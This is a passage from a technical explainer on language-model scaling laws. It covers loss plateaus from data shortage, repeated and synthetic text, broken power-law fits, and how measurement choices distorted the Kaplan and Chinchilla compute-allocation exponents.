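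Kaplan and colleagues were therefore right that their laws could not all continue, and the one that had to be replaced was their 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Developers who kept following that rule would have seen loss flatten because of how they divided their compute. By the Chinchilla formula, a run of 10⁴ petaflop/s-days under the 2020 rule would train about a trillion parameters on 130 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.04. The best split of the same compute gives 1.92, and a run with the best split could reach 2.04 with about a sixteenth of the compute. As budgets grew, the decline in reducible loss under the 2020 rule would have approached C^(−0.076), half the exponent that the best split allows.

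## Plateaus caused by a shortage of data

Developers who followed the 2020 rule trained on too little text, but they had more available and could fix the problem by training smaller models on more of it. When a developer has no more text to add, loss levels off above the floor as models grow, at a value that the Chinchilla formula predicts.

### A fixed amount of text

If D stays fixed in the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β while N grows, the parameter term shrinks towards zero and the loss settles at

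E + B/D^β

With a trillion tokens of text, the data term is 0.18 and the loss levels off at 1.87, while with ten trillion they are 0.09 and 1.78. The first two columns of losses below are for putting all extra compute into parameters, and the last is for the best split of compute between parameters and data when text is unlimited.

| Compute (FLOP) | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | Best split, unlimited text |
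|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² | 2.031 | 2.138 | 2.031 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 1.943 | 1.946 | 1.929 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.903 | 1.858 | 1.858 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.885 | 1.818 | 1.808 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.876 | 1.800 | 1.773 |
| No limit | 1.869 | 1.784 | 1.690 |

A trillion tokens is about the right amount of text for a training run of 6 × 10²² operations. Increasing the compute 10,000-fold with the same text lowers the loss by 0.155, compared with 0.258 if the text is unlimited. More than four fifths of the 0.155 reduction comes from the first hundredfold increase in compute.

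On a plot of loss against compute, the curve for a fixed amount of text gradually separates from the compute-optimal curve and then flattens. A researcher can't identify the cause from the shape alone, because the compute-optimal curve also flattens eventually, at the floor. One who fitted a floor to the trillion-token column would get 1.87 and wrongly conclude that the last 0.18 nats were unpredictable.

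The formula also shows how much a developer can still gain by enlarging the model after the text runs out. When compute is split optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term, so removing it entirely would cut the reducible loss to 55 per cent of its value. Achieving the same cut by scaling parameters and data together would take about 50 times the compute, whatever the size of the dataset. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar figure of up to two orders of magnitude. Larger models can only approach this limit, because reaching it would take infinitely many parameters.

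A shortage of text limits a neural scaling law much as a magnet's small size cuts off a physical one. The Chinchilla curves for different amounts of text D coincide if one multiplies the reducible loss by D^0.28 and divides the number of parameters N by D^0.82, just as the curves for magnets of different widths coincide after rescaling. But a developer can train on the same text more than once, which has no equivalent for a small magnet.

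### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, to find out what repeated text is worth. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data, D′. If U is the number of unique tokens and r the number of passes after the first,

D′ = U + U·r*·(1 − e^(−r/r*))

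The fitted value of r*, the constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, was about 15. By this formula, 4 passes over a text are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 40 are worth 14.9, and the total can never exceed 16. Repetition can therefore divide the data term by at most 2.2 (16^0.28), which for a trillion unique tokens would lower it from 0.18 to 0.08. Muennighoff and colleagues applied a similar limit to parameters, since a model can also be too large for its text.

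In the largest comparison in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. By the Chinchilla constants, this difference is about 2 per cent of the reducible loss, so repeating data a few times raises the loss very little compared with using new data.

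The formula has a serious gap, however, because it can't represent a loss that rises. Several of the team's own models got worse when they had too many parameters or made too many passes, which Muennighoff and colleagues expected better training methods to prevent. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, filled the gap with a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, they count repeated tokens as new ones in the Chinchilla formula and add

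P·r·N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Larger models and smaller texts both increase the penalty, so scaling up can eventually do harm.

To test their law, Lovelace and colleagues used three formulas to choose models for the same 500 million unique tokens, then trained those models. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. When they doubled the compute from 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, perplexity worsened from 18.95 to 20.44 for the model chosen with the original Chinchilla formula, which counts every repeated token as new and so led to ten passes over the data. With the most detailed version of their own law, they chose a model with about three times as many parameters and trained it for only three passes, and perplexity improved from 18.48 to 17.73. A plot of only the Chinchilla results would have suggested that more compute makes models worse.

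The best number of passes also depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that, for a fixed amount of unique text, it fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. A second pass was worth nearly as much as new text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

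Their fitted formula also gives a point beyond which more compute raises the loss, however a developer divides it between parameters and passes over the text. With 500 million unique tokens, that point comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Doubling the text to a billion unique tokens moves the point to 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, which takes nearly four times the compute.

Chai and Xiong kept the same training recipe throughout, so their turning point depends partly on that recipe. The order of the text also mattered. Repeating each block of text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out, although the model saw every token the same number of times either way.

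### Better use of a fixed text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and compute were unlimited. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and tried several ways of applying compute to it.

With standard settings, the loss eventually rose with more passes, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The best loss was 3.75. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss fell steadily with size and followed

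L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. The rise in loss had therefore come from the training recipe, but the plateau remained.

The team lowered the plateau further by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their outputs. Models trained from different random starting points learn somewhat different things from the text, so together they can predict better than one large model. The fitted limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models was 3.17. The team estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

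That limit comes from fitting curves to the results of other fits, each with only a few points. The gain measured without that extrapolation is smaller but still large. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters together did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the text. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, around a ten-thousandth of what leading models train on. Loss fell with the amount of text at nearly the same rate under every recipe, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that holds at larger scales, better methods have the same effect as multiplying D once. They would lower the plateau, but each further improvement would still require as large a percentage increase in text as before.

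Their exponent of 1.02 for parameters is three times the Chinchilla value of 0.34, so the plateau arrives quickly. Under the fitted formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 nats of the plateau. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong form when text is scarce, because it treats the effects of model size and data as separate. They fitted experiments with scarce text much better using a law that links the two. The numbers in the first table therefore illustrate the mechanism but may poorly predict how fast a real model would level off.

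### Redundant text

A dataset can be short of information even if developers never repeat it, because many web pages contain nearly the same information. In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters to study sub-scaling, their term for loss improving more slowly than a fitted law predicts. A curve fitted to the first 5 billion tokens of training predicted lower losses than the models later achieved, and the gap was wider for larger models.

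They blame two causes. One is density, their measure of how tightly the passages in a dataset cluster around the same subjects and wording. Models with 100 million and 800 million parameters both gained less from additional text when the dataset was dense. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this directly because D is the total number of tokens, whether they come from originals or near-copies. If a developer used up the varied text in a collection and moved on to near-copies, the law would seem to break, even though the same number of varied tokens might have kept the loss on the predicted curve.

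The other cause is training a small model on far more text than its size warrants. But the Chinchilla formula already predicts this slowdown. With the number of parameters N fixed, the loss levels off at E + A/N^α because the model has too few parameters. Chen and colleagues' compute fits for this part of the study also omit the floor, which makes the exponent of any loss curve appear to shrink.

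Their experiments are better evidence than their theory. Taken literally, their formula for redundant data implies that performance gets worse as samples are added, but they mean only that each added sample helps less. The finding about density is still useful because developers can check the density of their data before concluding that a scaling law has failed. Better text selection can also lower the loss at the same compute (see the section on the largest models).

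### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They excluded low-quality text and multiplied the total by two to five because developers can train on the same text several times. Multiplying the 300 trillion by four for repeated passes would therefore count repetition twice.

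"Will we run out of data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That stock would be enough for a compute-optimal training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a scale the paper expected developers to reach in 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text would use up the stock sooner, in 2027 if they used five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and in 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio.

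More recent estimates have barely changed the date. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, put the stock at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens and said developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027. The training sets of leading models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cited the range of 2026 to 2032. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the limit for a compute-optimal run. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI reports, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years.

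Some languages are already short of data. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering a standard web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of the web, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

By the Chinchilla constants, training on the whole public stock of 300 trillion tokens would leave a data term of only 0.04 nats per token, or about 0.01 nats per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimates of the floor differ by up to 0.07 nats per byte. If the formula holds for more than 200 times as much text as Chinchilla had, a developer who used the whole stock couldn't tell from the loss curve alone whether the model was limited by a shortage of data or by the floor. The remaining loss above the floor could still affect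 what the model can do.

### Text written by models

Language models can write as much text as a developer will pay for. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 30 trillion a year. Whether such text can replace human writing as training data depends on what it leaves out.

Language models learn common facts and phrases better than rare ones, and developers often set them to favour likely words, so rare material disappears from their output. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, derives the effect on the scaling law. Like the theory of skills learned in order of frequency, it assumes that the i-th most common item in human text has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A model trained on more human text learns ever rarer items, and its loss keeps falling as a power law. But if the text comes from a model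 that never produces items beyond rank k, a model trained on it misses items with a total frequency of at least about k^(−α), however much of that text it sees. Its loss therefore levels off, as it does when a data spectrum is cut short. When each model learns from the previous one's output, more rare material can disappear each time, which researchers call model collapse.

The argument assumes that model-written text replaces human text. If the human text stays in the training set, the rare items stay too. Kim and colleagues tested this with a model of 300 million parameters trained on their 200 million tokens. They had it write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the best single model of its size and roughly matched 3.43, the fitted limit for a single model of any size, even though the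 generated text contains no information that wasn't already in the original tokens. The second model probably in effect averages what it learns from the text with what the first model learned, much as the group of separate models did. Such generated text helps a developer extract more from the human text and so get closer to the plateau that the human text sets.

The *AI Index* finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining larger models. It reports that mixing real and synthetic text can make pretraining five to ten times faster, but the finished models don't surpass those trained on real text. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well at small sizes or on narrow tasks, but those gains haven't carried over to large general-purpose models.

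Generated data is more promising where a computer can check the answers. Checking whether a program passes its tests, or whether a solution to a mathematical problem is correct, gives the next model information that the first model's guesses didn't contain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of generated tokens when it trained its R1 model to reason. This happened after pretraining, however, so it is weak evidence about the loss curve for ordinary text. Epoch AI also suggests that images, audio and video could enlarge the stock of public training data tenfold or more, if training on them proves as useful as training on text.

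Outsiders can't easily tell how much synthetic text leading developers use in pretraining, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the sizes of their training sets. Some synthetic text gets in by accident. The *AI Index* cites research by the firm Graphite estimating that more than half of newly published online content has been written by AI since January 2025. Developers are also buying human writing. Amazon licensed the archive and current output of the New York Times in 2025, and willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* forecasts that AI companies will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

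### The signature of a data shortage

A plateau caused by a shortage of text moves down when a developer adds new text, and stays put when the developer adds only parameters or, after the first few, more passes. The other two plateaus in the Chinchilla formula respond differently:

| Change to the training run | Short of text | Short of parameters | Close to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | No gain, or a rise if weight decay is too low | Loss falls | No gain |
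| More passes over the same text | A gain for a few passes, then none, or a rise | Little gain | No gain |
| New, varied text | Loss falls to a lower plateau | Little gain | No gain |

The new text must be varied and must resemble the text used to measure the loss. Otherwise the plateau might not move even if the model was short of data. The training recipe must also stay the same, because Kim and colleagues lowered a plateau without adding any text.

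A developer who has already used all the available text can instead test the same model on less, training it on half of the text and then a quarter. If the text is the limit, the plateau should rise by a predictable amount each time. With a trillion tokens, halving the text raises the predicted plateau by about 0.04 nats, which a careful experiment could detect. With 300 trillion, the rise is less than 0.01 nats, which may be too small to detect, since Kim and colleagues found that changing the random starting point alone shifted their fitted limits by up to 0.02.

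## Bends where one regime gives way to another

The Chinchilla formula already allows for a loss curve that flattens because it is near its floor or because data is limited. A loss curve can also bend because its exponent changes, as the exponent relating drag on a sphere to its speed does when inertia becomes more important than viscosity. This change of slope on logarithmic axes is called a break, and it can make the curve gentler or steeper.

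### The first break in a learning curve

The best-documented break comes at the start of the learning curve, which Hestness and colleagues divided into the flat, falling and flat regions described earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they saw the first region give way to the second when they trained networks to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. With fewer than about 25 training images of each kind, the networks did no better than guessing, and their loss was about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. With more images, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.35.

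Someone who had tested only the smallest training sets, in the first region, would have concluded that more data didn't help. Hestness and colleagues never reached the final flat region with real data, although they confirmed on toy problems that it exists. Language models passed the first region long ago, so the important question now is whether the middle region is a single power law or several joined together.

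### A formula with breaks in it

Astrophysicists often describe their measurements with power laws that change exponent smoothly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same kind of formula to neural networks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as loss, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute. The symbol ∏ multiplies together one bracket for each break. The constant a is the value that y approaches as x grows, which for loss is the floor. The height of the curve depends on b, and c₀ is the exponent before the first break. Each break has three constants of its own: dᵢ is the scale at which it happens, cᵢ is how much the exponent changes, and fᵢ is how gradual the change is.

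When x is much smaller than d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is much larger than d, the 1 is negligible and the bracket is approximately (x/d)^(−c₁), which changes the exponent from c₀ to c₀ + c₁. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a floor. If c₀ = 0, the curve starts flat, like the region where networks perform no better than chance.

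Suppose that reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.15 up to 10²⁴ operations and 0.05 afterwards. Then a = 0, because the floor has already been subtracted, c₀ = 0.15, c₁ = −0.10 and d = 10²⁴. Setting b to 876 gives losses close to those of the Chinchilla law. These illustrative constants don't describe any real model.

| Compute (FLOP) | No break | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 3) |
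|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 10²² | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²³ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute well before the break and a million times well after it. The effect would still look small on a plot of total loss. With the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 added, the loss at 10²⁶ operations is 1.86 after a sharp break and 1.80 without one, a difference of less than 4 per cent.

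A gradual break can also be detected earlier than a sharp one. At 10²² operations, a hundredth of the compute at which the break occurs, the gradual curve's local exponent is already 0.13. The sharp curve's is still 0.15, and any change is too small to measure.

### How well the formula extrapolates

Caballero and colleagues tested their broken law by fitting it to results from smaller training sets and predicting the results from larger ones. They compared it with four rivals: a pure power law, a power law plus a constant, and two forms that also allow for a slow start near random guessing. The broken law gave the best predictions in 50 of 72 image-classification tests and 15 of 20 language tests. No rival did best in more than 10 image tests or 2 language tests.

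The advantage of Caballero and colleagues' broken law almost disappears for the loss of a plain language model, the quantity that matters most here. The broken law was the most accurate formula for three of the five such models tested, which had 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters. But a power law plus a constant was within 0.2 per cent of the held-out losses for all five, and the broken law was within 0.1 per cent. These curves therefore gave little sign of any bend beyond the one the constant produces. Allowing for breaks improved predictions much more for error rates on images. In one test, the power law plus a constant was off by about 13 per cent and the broken law by 0.7 per cent.

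Caballero and colleagues also found a limit on what any such formula can predict. They trained a small Transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve became much steeper at about 415 examples. The formula could predict the rest of the curve only if it was fitted to results that reached at least 720 examples. To test whether noise was the cause, they generated a perfectly smooth version of the curve, and the fit still needed points up to the break at about 415.

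They concluded that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break well beyond the measured range. Below 10²⁴ operations, the sharp column in the table matches the column with no break, so data from that range contain no information about d or c₁. The Göttingen engineers' measurements from below the drag crisis likewise contained no information about it.

### Breaks that move

Developers rarely change one quantity at a time. In May 2026 Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the formula to several inputs, such as parameters, training text, training steps and learning rate. A break in the new formula can occur where a product of powers of the inputs reaches a fixed value, for example

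N^p · D^q = d

If p and q were both 1, a model with ten times the parameters would reach the break with a tenth of the text. In principle, researchers could locate a break using small models and a lot of text, which takes little compute, and then calculate where larger models should reach it. Physicists similarly forecast a large magnet's cutoff from those of several small ones. The new formula also has terms for overfitting and for badly chosen settings, so it can represent a loss that rises.

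The new formula gave the best predictions in 14 of 23 image tests and 8 of 9 language tests. On data from the original Chinchilla experiments, its typical error was 0.4 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for a formula of the Chinchilla form. On the experiments with repeated text by Muennighoff and colleagues, its error was 0.8 per cent, against 6 per cent for their formula. These gains don't prove that the curves contain breaks, because the new formula also lets the effects of model size and amount of training text depend on each other, which the Chinchilla formula does not.

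Predicting performance past a break is still limited. Caballero and colleagues trained networks on a puzzle whose answer depends on 4 of 40 inputs, and the networks had to learn which four. They made no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Even with noise-free simulated data, the 2026 formula could extrapolate past a break only when some of the fitted points lay close to the break.

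### Bottlenecks that take over in turn

A formula with breaks describes a bend without explaining it. The simplest explanation is that the loss is a sum of several terms that shrink at different rates. A term that shrinks quickly may be the largest at first, but the slowest-shrinking term eventually becomes the largest. A sum of falling power laws can therefore bend only towards a gentler slope, so a loss curve that became steeper would need another explanation.

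Hestness and colleagues found that the limit on speech recognition performance shifted from the amount of data to the number of parameters as the training set grew. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recorded speech, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours.

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out a more complicated case mathematically. Their model resembles the solvable one of Maloney and colleagues, in which the data have many underlying features of decreasing variance. The correct answer is a weighted sum of those features, and the weights decrease too. The network sees only N random mixtures of the features and has to estimate the answer from them. Paquette and colleagues followed the training step by step, with a fresh example at each step, so unlike Maloney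 and colleagues they could derive a scaling law for compute. Leaving out constant factors, they found that the loss after r steps is

L ≈ r^(−σ₁) + N^(−τ₁) + N^(−τ₂)·r^(−σ₂) + r^(−σ₃)

The first term comes from features the network has not had time to learn. The second is the loss that a network with N parameters could never remove. The third arises because the random mixing spreads the important features across many directions, some of which the network learns very slowly. The fourth is noise from the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the best adjustment at each step from only a few examples.

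Suppose the typical size of the j-th feature is j^(−0.7) and its weight in the answer is j^(−1.2). For a network with 1,000 parameters, and again ignoring constant factors, the formulas of Paquette and colleagues give a curve with two bends. After a brief start, the loss falls as r^(−1.29) while noise is the main obstacle. At about 1,000 steps the smeared features become the main obstacle, and the loss falls only as r^(−0.29). At about 16,000 steps the loss reaches the limit set by the network's size and stops falling.

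Paquette and colleagues show that, with a fixed compute budget, it is always better to stop near the first bend and spend the remaining compute on a larger network than to train through the slow stretch. In this example, parameters and steps should both grow as the square root of compute, the same proportion that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. The loss of the best runs then falls as C^(−0.64). The bends in individual runs therefore leave no bend in the curve of best runs, which is what a compute scaling law describes.

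The "phases" in the title are different combinations of bottlenecks. There are four, two of which divide further to make seven cases in all:

| Phase | What limits the loss at the best stopping point | Does the training algorithm matter? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Features not yet learned, and the size of the network | No |
| II | Features not yet learned, and smeared features | No |
| III | Noise, and smeared features | Yes |
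| IV | Noise, together with either the size of the network or features not yet learned | Yes |

The phase depends on how quickly the features and their weights shrink, which depends on the data and the task. A developer who scales up on the same kind of data stays in one phase, but moving to a different kind of data could change the phase and therefore the exponent. A better algorithm could do the same in phases III and IV, because it might reduce the noise.

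Even within one phase, the exponent settles slowly. Paquette and colleagues used a day of computing on one A100, a chip widely used for training AI, and the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they reached. Close to the boundary between two phases, the drift can last over a very wide range of compute. They regard this as a possible warning about scaling laws fitted to experiments. On a plot, the drift would look more like the slight curvature in Kleiber's law than like a break. It is uncertain how far the warning applies to language models, since this theory, like that of Maloney and colleagues, leaves out feature learning.

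### Optimisers and architectures

If noise from training can set the exponent, the optimiser could cause a break. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* appears to give an example. It compares five optimisers on Transformers with 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For the standard optimiser, AdamW, a single power law plus a floor fits the losses fairly well, with an exponent of 0.074 and a floor of 1.04. A formula with two power-law terms, whose exponents are about 0.2 and 0.03, fits much better. The second term becomes larger than the first near 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, in the middle of the measured range.

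There is good reason to doubt that this break is real, because it depends on how one counts compute. Only 7 million of the smallest model's 46 million parameters (about 15 per cent) lie outside the tables that encode vocabulary, compared with 90 per cent in the largest model. Counting the vocabulary parameters therefore inflates the compute of the small models far more than that of the large ones, which makes the early part of the curve look steeper. Without them, a single power law fits as well as two.

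Adding the second term also lowers the fitted floor from 1.04 to 0.11 nats per token. That is implausibly low, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate 0.317 nats per byte, or about 1.3 nats for a four-byte token. The two exponents are nearly the same for all five optimisers, so even if the bend is real, the comparison gives no reason to attribute the bend to the optimiser.

The evidence that architecture can produce a bend is clearer. The experiments behind the 2020 scaling law included LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can draw directly on every earlier token in its context. The two predicted the early tokens of a passage about equally well, but further into the passage, the LSTMs' loss levelled off while the Transformers' kept falling.

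This bend appeared in loss plotted against position in the text, but a similar one could appear in loss plotted against training data. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, more training text lets a model learn links between more distant tokens. An architecture that can't use those links would at some point stop benefiting from more text, and a team that had studied only LSTMs might have mistaken the resulting plateau for the entropy of text.

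### Error that rises before it falls

Some scaling curves change direction. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. The usual explanation is that error peaks when the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. At that size, the network has essentially one way to fit every example, including those with errors, and that fit tends to give erratic predictions between the examples. A larger network has many ways to fit the same examples, and training tends to find a smoother one.

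Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate and found that as width increased, the loss fell, rose, and then fell again. Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to this curve using two breaks, one at each change of direction. The rival formulas can't represent such a curve because each can only produce one that always rises or always falls.

The error can rise with network size and then fall again in still larger networks, so a rise alone doesn't show that larger models will keep getting worse. If an experiment ended on the rising part, scaling would seem to have reversed, as at the formal "wall" of Coveney and Succi. Large language models are unlikely to show this peak if they see most of their text only once or a few times, since they don't fit it exactly. The peak is more of a concern when developers repeat a small dataset many times, but a rise in loss could then also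 be ordinary overfitting that better settings would fix.

### Breaks in a developer's favour

In the formula of Caballero and colleagues, a positive c₁ makes the curve steeper, so each further increase in scale brings a larger gain than the old law predicted. Choosing the training data more carefully can produce this change. In a dataset gathered at random, more and more of the new examples repeat what the network has already learned. In 2022 Sorscher and colleagues reported that error could fall faster than a power law if researchers kept only the most useful examples at each dataset size. Caballero and colleagues later found that their formula could extrapolate such a curve.

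The plot's horizontal axis counts only the examples that remain after pruning, but someone first has to gather and sort a larger collection to find the best subset of a given size. Pruning therefore saves compute more reliably than it saves data. The evidence comes from image classification, so it doesn't establish that pruning would change the exponent for language models.

A new training method can look like a favourable break while barely changing the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* introduces ADANA, an optimiser that draws on a longer history of adjustments as training goes on. AdamW needs up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, a saving of that size lowers reducible loss by about 5 per cent. The paper reports that the advantage lasts, and even grows, as models get larger, but the fitted exponents for the two optimisers are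 almost identical, so ADANA's curve is better described as lower than AdamW's and roughly parallel to it.

Hestness and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2017. In their experiments, better architectures and optimisers moved the curve down but left its slope unchanged, and the team had yet to find anything that altered the exponent. On a plot of the best model from each year, the switch to a better method would appear as a sudden drop between two stretches with the same slope. If developers made such switches regularly, the points would follow a steeper line than the one for any single method. A pause in new methods would look like a break, even if every method were still following its own law.

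### Can enough breaks fit anything?

Caballero and colleagues admit that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. It starts with three constants and gains three more with every break. In one set of tests, they used published results for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in eight sizes. They fitted the formula to results from the seven smaller models and predicted those of the largest. With one break, the formula has six constants, so it was almost certain to pass close to the seven points. Its predictions for the largest model were accurate in the examples they show, but they note that results on many other tasks were too noisy to predict from seven points.

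Their main defence is that they judge the formula by its predictions for points left out of the fit. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the few largest points available for fitting, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the points set aside. An unnecessary break would usually make those predictions worse.

The 2026 paper has a stronger answer. It compares the new formula with three simplified versions that can approximate the same range of curves. If flexibility explained the formula's success, all four should predict about equally well. On the experiments with repeated text, the full formula had an error of 0.8 per cent, while the simplified versions had errors between 1.5 and 2 per cent. The new formula seems to do better because of the particular way it combines its terms.

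This is good evidence that broken power laws are useful near breaks that the data already cover, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast losses beyond the largest training run, because a formula that allows another break at any scale is compatible with almost any future loss. A power law with a floor and no breaks gives one value at each scale, so a single large, well-run training run can contradict it. A researcher could always then add a break and fit the new point, but no one would have reason to trust the revised curve until it predicted the next, still larger run.

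## How to tell a real bend from a faulty measurement

When a training run departs from a fitted law, the cause may be a change in how models learn, or a mistake in training them, counting their parameters or fitting the curve. Researchers have traced one such mistake in detail. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put it near C^0.5. Nobody published a tested explanation of the difference until 2024.

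### How a fault of method looked like a law

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually towards the end of training, had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results. Kaplan and colleagues had spread this decline over about 131 billion tokens for every model, so a run they evaluated before that point had not yet benefited from it.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this idea and several others with more than 900 training runs. They imitated the 2020 set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one feature at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best number of parameters on two collections of web text. Each row keeps the corrections above it unless noted.

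| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each size, with no decline | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The exponents in the top row are higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 before adjusting for batch size.

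The largest correction comes from counting the computation in a model's output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this computation out. It makes up about 10 per cent of the total in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained, but about 90 per cent in the smallest.

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 set-up it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For a small model, that was at least as long as the entire best training run. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warm-up, so the best model size at low compute looked smaller than it should have, and the best size appeared to grow too fast as compute increased. The batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model, had a similar effect. At about 524,000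 tokens, it left the small models with only a few hundred adjustments in total.

The suspected cause turned out to be minor. Matching the learning-rate decline to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the exponent in the last row of the table is close to one half without any decline. A declining learning rate lowers the loss but barely changes the best split of compute between parameters and text.

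Goodness of fit did not reveal the fault, because the lines fitted about equally well before and after the correction. R², the share of variation that a fitted line explains, was 0.998 and 0.999 for the faulty set-up and 0.998 and 0.997 for the corrected one. On RefinedWeb, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the faulty exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85, far from the corrected value. Such an interval accounts for random scatter in the measurements but not for an error that affects small models more than large ones.

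The plot of loss against compute would not have exposed the mistake either. Poor training made the small models' losses too high, and leaving the output layer out of the count made their compute look too low. Porian and colleagues found that these two errors nearly cancelled, so the first and last set-ups gave almost the same loss curve. A developer could have had a forecast of loss that looked sound but a bad rule for choosing the model's size.

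### A power law that came from the counting

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song showed how much of the discrepancy follows from counting alone. They started from the Chinchilla formula and asked what researchers would have found had they ignored embedding parameters, which encode the vocabulary, and studied only models as small as those of 2020. For the Chinchilla family of models, the total number of parameters is approximately

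N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. The second term matters a great deal in a small model and hardly at all in a large one. If the best total size follows a power law of compute, the best N can't follow one too. Their formula for its local exponent, with refitted Chinchilla constants, gives these values:

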